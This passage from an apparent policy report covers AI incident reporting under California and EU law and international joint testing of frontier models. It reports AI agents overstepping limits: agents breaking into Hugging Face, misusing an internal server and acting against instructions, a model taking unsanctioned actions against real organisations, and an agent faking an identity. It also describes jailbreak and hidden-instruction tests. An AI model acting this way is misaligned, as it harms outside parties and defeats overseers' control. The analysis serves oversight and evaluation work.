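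Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people who relied on them. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone. That description of the problem is fair, but the reply doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards.

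SB 53 gives Bonta another route, because a large developer can be fined for making misleading claims about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own published safety framework. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) describes the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders can quickly check whether a document is missing, but they can rarely tell that a company has failed to report an incident they have never heard of.

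### Which authorities have shown results?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident reviews and cross-border information sharing.

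Even the places with the best-known laws have published very little evidence that the reporting works.

| Authority | Evidence of receiving reports | Evidence of acting |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No annual summary yet; the first is due on 1 January 2027 | Explained why the July attack fell below its threshold |
| California attorney general | OpenAI's alleged acknowledgement of more than 80 incidents, made to investigators | Served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November |
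| New York's new office | None, since the law is not yet in force | None yet |
| European Commission | OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face | Reportedly questioned both companies and plans formal investigations |

California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists the January deadline and no filing so far. The summary will contain only anonymised totals for incidents the office has reviewed. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies didn't look, or that they looked and decided that what they found fell below the threshold. The office could make the total more useful by also publishing how many reports came from the public and how many it rejected as below the threshold.

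*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later legislation. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

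This is a reasonable approach for a state that doesn't yet know which rules it needs, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence. The July attack was the kind of event that legislators would want to learn from. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies triage, or deciding which reports deserve attention first, as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can recognize which unusual log entries are dangerous.

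### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published on 18 September, argues that the existing rules don't reliably lead companies to report incidents, let outsiders investigate them or share the lessons. It recommends that policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
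4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Requiring companies to report incidents during training and evaluation is the easiest of these changes to defend, because most of the summer's known incidents happened during tests. It would also settle the argument over the EU's research exemption. California's law already covers internal models, so the obstacle there is how much harm an incident must cause before it has to be reported.

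Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it. But an agent using stolen passwords won't identify itself, so a register of the network addresses each developer uses for testing would be more dependable than a label the agent attaches to its own messages. The register would still fail if the agent acted through someone else's computer.

The European Commission wants companies to keep records continuously because it considers the relevant information scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Storing everything that millions of agents do would be expensive and would put customers' secrets at risk, so a law should probably require full logs for tests of dangerous abilities and shorter retention for routine work.

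The last recommendation addresses the failure behind the Washington air collision, where officials didn't act on the many warnings they had. A regulator could require a developer to state what it will change, by when, and how anyone could tell whether the change worked.

The recommendations on near-misses, safe harbour and independent investigation are harder to put into practice, and there are decent arguments against each.

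### A near-miss rule that officials could cope with

The usual objection to mandatory near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. Hospitals in England record nearly 7,000 events a day, and AI agents could easily produce more. When Anthropic searched its records, it first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, of which four turned out to involve serious incidents. A rule requiring a report for each of the 9.2 million would be useless.

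Developers could instead report immediately when an agent does any of the following without instructions:

- enters or changes a computer system that belongs to someone outside the company
- gains administrator rights or disables monitoring
- copies a frontier model's weights
- sends a command to physical equipment

Staff could apply these tests without deciding how dangerous the event was, a judgment OpenAI's staff got wrong in June. Companies could report events with the same cause together and state how many there were, so that one faulty test wouldn't require 20 forms. They could report less serious events as quarterly totals. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and they could include the totals with those summaries.

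Officials could probably manage the number of reports at first. If six companies each reported 100 events a year, that would be fewer than two reports a day. This is a rough guess based on the figure of 80 in California's complaint, which has no clear time period. The number could rise quickly as companies run more agents, and officials should be able to raise or lower the threshold without new legislation.

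Near-miss reporting faces other objections besides volume. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near-miss as an open question. No near-miss system for AI is widely used yet, so none has been shown to work. As with US crash reporting, a company could also monitor less so that it discovers fewer events. Legislators could reduce that temptation by requiring companies to monitor high-risk tests and fining those that don't.

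Even a good reporting threshold for developers would miss some cases that only customers see. When the water company's agent raised the chlorine dose in March, only the engineer on shift saw it. The developer would have nothing to report unless the engineer told somebody, so a near-miss rule also needs a simple way for customers to report.

### A safe harbour that doesn't excuse negligence

Existing law gives companies little reason to report anything they could plausibly keep secret. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. The European Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a report can still give investigators all the evidence they need to prove it. act legal compares the Commission's position with the EU's data-protection law, under which reporting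 a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, and asks whether the principle will hold in practice.

A useful safe harbour could waive regulatory fines for an event if the company reports it promptly and completely, didn't cause it deliberately or recklessly, preserves the logs, and fixes the problem before resuming the activity. Victims could still sue and use the logs as evidence.

OpenAI's warnings in June and July show how the safe harbour might work. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June the next day, the state would not have fined it for letting agents misuse an internal server. If it had then restarted the tests on 7 July without dealing with the agents' behaviour, the safe harbour would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face four days later, and OpenAI's own report would have shown that it knew about the danger. The safe harbour would therefore make it riskier for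 a company to ignore a warning it had reported.

The strongest argument against safe harbour is that it may achieve little. A $1 million fine is small for a frontier developer, whose lawyers worry more about private lawsuits, investors, and attorneys general who can use other laws, as Bonta has. A regulator can waive its own fine but can't protect the company from these, and a legislature that did would take compensation away from people who were harmed. Safe harbour is more valuable in the EU, where a fine can reach 3% of turnover, but the Commission would also give up more by offering it.

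Companies shouldn't be rewarded with protection for reporting serious incidents that the law plainly requires them to report. It makes more sense to protect reports of near-misses below the mandatory threshold and early reports of events whose seriousness is still unclear. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right. After a year or two, officials could compare the number and quality of reports with what they find by sampling companies' logs, and drop the protection if it hasn't produced any new information.

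### Investigators who can demand the logs

GovAI describes the summer's outside investigations as limited and voluntary. They produced concrete lessons, but OpenAI excluded its own safeguards and response from their scope. Even the EU, which has the broadest rules of the three, requires neither an independent investigation after an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

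An investigator with legal powers could set the scope and the dates, copy the logs before anyone changed them, and interview the staff who made the decisions. In the July case, the investigator would ask the on-call team why the test continued after 27 June and find out who approved the restart on 7 July. The investigator could publish the facts after a few weeks and the causes later. The company could object to the release of a trade secret, but not to a conclusion because it was embarrassing.

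California needs a safety investigator even though its attorney general, Bonta, can already issue subpoenas and got results within weeks. His job is to prove that OpenAI broke the law, so the company's lawyers will sensibly advise its engineers to say as little as possible, and much of the evidence may stay sealed if the two sides settle. A safety investigator would ask different questions, and the answers would be useful to Anthropic or Google even if OpenAI had done nothing illegal. The state also needs rules about what safety investigators can pass to prosecutors.

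The shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle. Few people outside the large companies can interpret tens of thousands of messages between agents, and Wijk and colleagues also needed about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own models to do it. Many of the best candidates work for organisations that depend on the large companies for access, or will later want a job at one of those companies. A public body would have to pay well and would need computing power and models that don't come from the company under investigation.

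Access to logs is also dangerous, because they can contain customers' data, details of unrepaired software flaws and methods that a rival or a foreign government would want. An investigator could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, provided the company can't control what the investigator looks at. It would be sensible to begin with a small team and a narrow trigger, such as an agent entering an outside organisation's systems. It would also be sensible to have the power to demand logs in place before the team is fully staffed, because even very good experts won't be able to say much if the company has deleted the logs before they arrive.

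## Joint testing by AI institutes and by companies

Most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Joint testing could give them a second assessment before anything goes wrong. The AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union have tried it three times since 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. These tests produced good evidence about why test results differ, but the models tested are now badly out of date.

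### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

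Along with changing its name, the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The network's main product in 2026 is guidance for outside evaluators, which members completed around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics, which include keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. Members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

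The network seems to have stopped running tests together. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise the network had published by October 2026 and found three, the latest from July 2025.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, at least three of them open |
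| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | Harmful requests and jailbreaks; some hacking tests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia, France, South Korea |
| Largest disagreement reported | 9.4 points, between the UK and US | 18.9% of Japanese answers, between people and an AI judge | 41% of tasks in one language, between people and an AI judge |

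### Three teams test one model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results of the pilot, in which three institutes gave the same tests to the same Llama model. The pilot is therefore the best evidence on how far teams can differ. The institutes used easy, well-known tests because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

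On the maths problems, the US institute scored the model at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%. All three had first shown the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US had used the same eight. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the final answer, and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that the test had caused more than 60% of the errors Singapore originally counted against the model.

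The reading test included questions that the passage didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the UK and Singapore had given the model basic instructions, while the US had told it to reason step by step and had spent time improving its prompts.

The right score to use depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a model for ordinary staff may care more about the result with basic instructions. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant, because someone who wants to misuse the model will also spend time improving the prompts.

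### Ten languages and an AI judge

In the later exercises the institutes divided up more of the work. For the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages, and native speakers at other institutes judged the answers. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking.

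The models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time in one case and 73.7% in the other. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and defences against jailbreaking were the weakest. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. Testing only in English would therefore have overstated the privacy problems in other languages and understated most of the others.

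A separate AI model judged each answer too. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason for disagreement was that an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human judge rejected it because it still helped.

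People in different countries can also reasonably disagree. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* came out of copyright in Canada in 2016. A prompt testing whether a model would help someone copy it illegally therefore made no sense there. An institute that simply accepted another's score could end up applying the other country's law.

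### Agents

The network published its agent exercise on 17 July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

In the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were ordinary requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The better agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other passed 23%.

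These rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by misusing a tool, and it could pass because it was incompetent. On leaks, the weaker agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

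AI judges did worse here than in the multilingual exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. A government that relied on an AI judge to compare two models could easily rank them in the wrong order.

For hacking, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two openly released models, labelled E and F. They first ran the same baseline and then each changed different settings. Most changes had little effect on success:

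- Changing the instructions made no significant difference.
- Removing one of the main tools also had little effect, because the agents found ways around the gap. But in one set of tasks, Model F used 120 times as much text as before to do so.
- Doubling the length limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small chunks of text) produced almost no extra successes.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. Other settings had already limited how random Model F could be.

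The closing summary of Seah and colleagues' report names the wrong model as the one sensitive to temperature.

Faults in the tests mattered more than some of these settings. The researchers found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task listed the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, a person could open the necessary file in a web browser, but the agents couldn't reach it from their test machines. Both models failed that task all ten times.

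The scores themselves are now out of date. At the baseline settings, Model E succeeded in about a tenth of its attempts at the harder set of hacking tasks, but a year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### What a second team adds

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Two institutes test the same model on the same 100 tasks.

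| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Detailed instructions, generous length limit | Basic instructions, short length limit |
| Tasks solved at first | 62 | 48 |
| Correct answers that the scoring software had rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Extra tasks solved with a longer limit | 0 | 5 |
| Tasks solved after corrections | 62 | 59 |
| Score after removing 8 broken tasks that neither could solve | 67% | 64% |

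If Institute B had worked alone, it would have seen nothing odd in its results and reported 48%, and the developer would have released the model without the extra safeguards. The 14-point gap led both teams to read the logs, where they found the errors. The remaining 3-point gap could come from the instructions, but with only 92 tasks it could easily be chance.

Chance strongly affects agents' test results. In the agent exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier hacking tasks on some attempts but not on others, so two teams that tried each task once could disagree even if both were honest and made no mistakes. Running five attempts per task reduced the uncertainty considerably, and running ten reduced it only a little more. For a dangerous ability, it may also make sense to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, since an attacker can keep trying.

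A second team is much less help with errors that both teams share. Institutes A and B would both have scored the eight broken tasks as failures, so comparing their scores would not have revealed that the tasks were broken. A second team also adds much less if the model can tell that it is in a test. In the agent exercise, one agent created a false identity and applied for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation. Repeating that test at other institutes with the same fake tools would not show what the agent would do with real ones.

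Institutes should therefore standardise only a common baseline, so that they can find mistakes like Singapore's. Beyond that, each team should try to do better in its own way, because a team that gets a much higher score has learned something the others need to know.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. Each company used its own tests, so this was not joint testing in the strict sense. But a rival has a good reason to look hard for faults and knows how to run a frontier model.

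The tests used simulated situations to look for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. The company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

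VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. It lists o4-mini among the resistant models, while Techzine lists it among those more likely to help with misuse. Both could be right, because a model might resist jailbreaks and still comply with a plain harmful request. If both companies had run the same tests on o4-mini, readers could have checked whether this explains the difference.

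The exchange had other limits. It covered models already in use, so any dangers it found would have come to light too late to stop their release. It left out GPT-5, which OpenAI launched the same month. Each company also had some reason to soften its published criticism, since its competitor was about to publish criticism of it.

The companies don't appear to have published a second exchange. Another would be more useful now that both companies' agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Each company could also run the other's tests on its own models and publish any differences in the scores.

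### Testing the models of 2026

Governments can test an unreleased model together if its developer agrees. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way. Both models are long out of date, but the arrangement is a better precedent for frontier models than the network's exercises, which mostly used models that anyone could download.

The best-documented institute test of a 2026 model is the UK's hacking test of Mythos 5, in which the model took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One institute ran that test. If three institutes each ran the same test, an agent would have three chances to escape, so institutes planning joint tests should agree on containment before they agree on prompts.

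OpenAI has accepted part of this, after its own agents took two unapproved actions by using the internet in ways their instructions forbade. Country News reports that the company promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other AI developers "in the coming weeks" to work on running high-risk tests safely. The group could start with a shared test environment that outsiders have tried to break out of. The US institute could then repeat the UK's test of Mythos 5 there and see whether the model still oversteps its instructions.

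### Who gets to run the model?

OpenAI and Microsoft have called for more shared evaluation, but the institutes mostly depend on developers for access. METR's investigators also depended on OpenAI for access after the July incident. An institute can download an open-weight model without asking, but it needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased model early enough for the results to affect the release. Pre-release tests would also miss models that stay inside the company, such as the main model in the July attack.

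The EU may be able to change this, since the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models under its own legal powers. But the Commission's duty to protect trade secrets could stop it from sharing much with the other nine members. A company might also object if evidence it had to give the Commission were passed to the US or Singapore.

Secrecy also makes joint testing harder for the most dangerous subjects. The pilot teams shared code and transcripts, which let them explain why their maths scores differed. Transcripts from a test about making a pathogen could contain instructions that no institute should share. UK AISI describes a post in which the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding sensitive details such as biological and hacking datasets. Institutes could do this by first comparing their set-ups on harmless tasks,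 where they can share everything, and then running the secret tasks separately with the same settings.

Members also have different roles. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, but found no record of Canada or Kenya running one. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The published records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain the difference.

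This division of labour is efficient, but it leaves some members unable to check the results. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could see errors in Kiswahili, but if the developer updated the model a month later, they might have to ask Singapore to rerun the test. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of an exercise. It would be enough for each of the ten institutes to be able to rerun a sample of the tasks rather than all of them.

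Participation is also voluntary for governments. The US helped to lead the pilot but did not take part in the agent exercise. It remains a member of the network, and CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, promised in February to "advocate for U.S. interests" there while supporting rigorous measurement. Those aims often coincide, but they might conflict if a joint test made an American model look worse than a foreign one.

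China's absence from the network is a bigger gap. The other institutes can download and test Chinese open models, but only after release. Chinese developers and officials also miss the chance to compare methods with the network. Joint testing with China could reasonably start with harmless calibration tests, which reveal little about anyone's weapons research or unreleased models. India isn't a member either, although the agent exercise included Hindi and Telugu.

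### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

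The criticism is fair. A company could sign the call, decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for its next model, and still have kept its promise. The call also sets no date, so nobody can say that a signatory is late. A much smaller promise would be easier to check. For example, each company could agree that, before June 2027, it will give two institutes the same unreleased model for four weeks and let them publish how far their results differed and why.

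On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The UN has the advantage of including China, which belongs to neither the network nor the Paris Call. But a Secretary-General can't make governments meet a deadline, and they would still have to decide who would do the overseeing and what access the overseers would have.

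Even a fast global agreement would take about a year, which is a long time in AI development. The network already has ten members, a common method and two testing platforms, so it could run another exercise on current models while diplomats negotiate.
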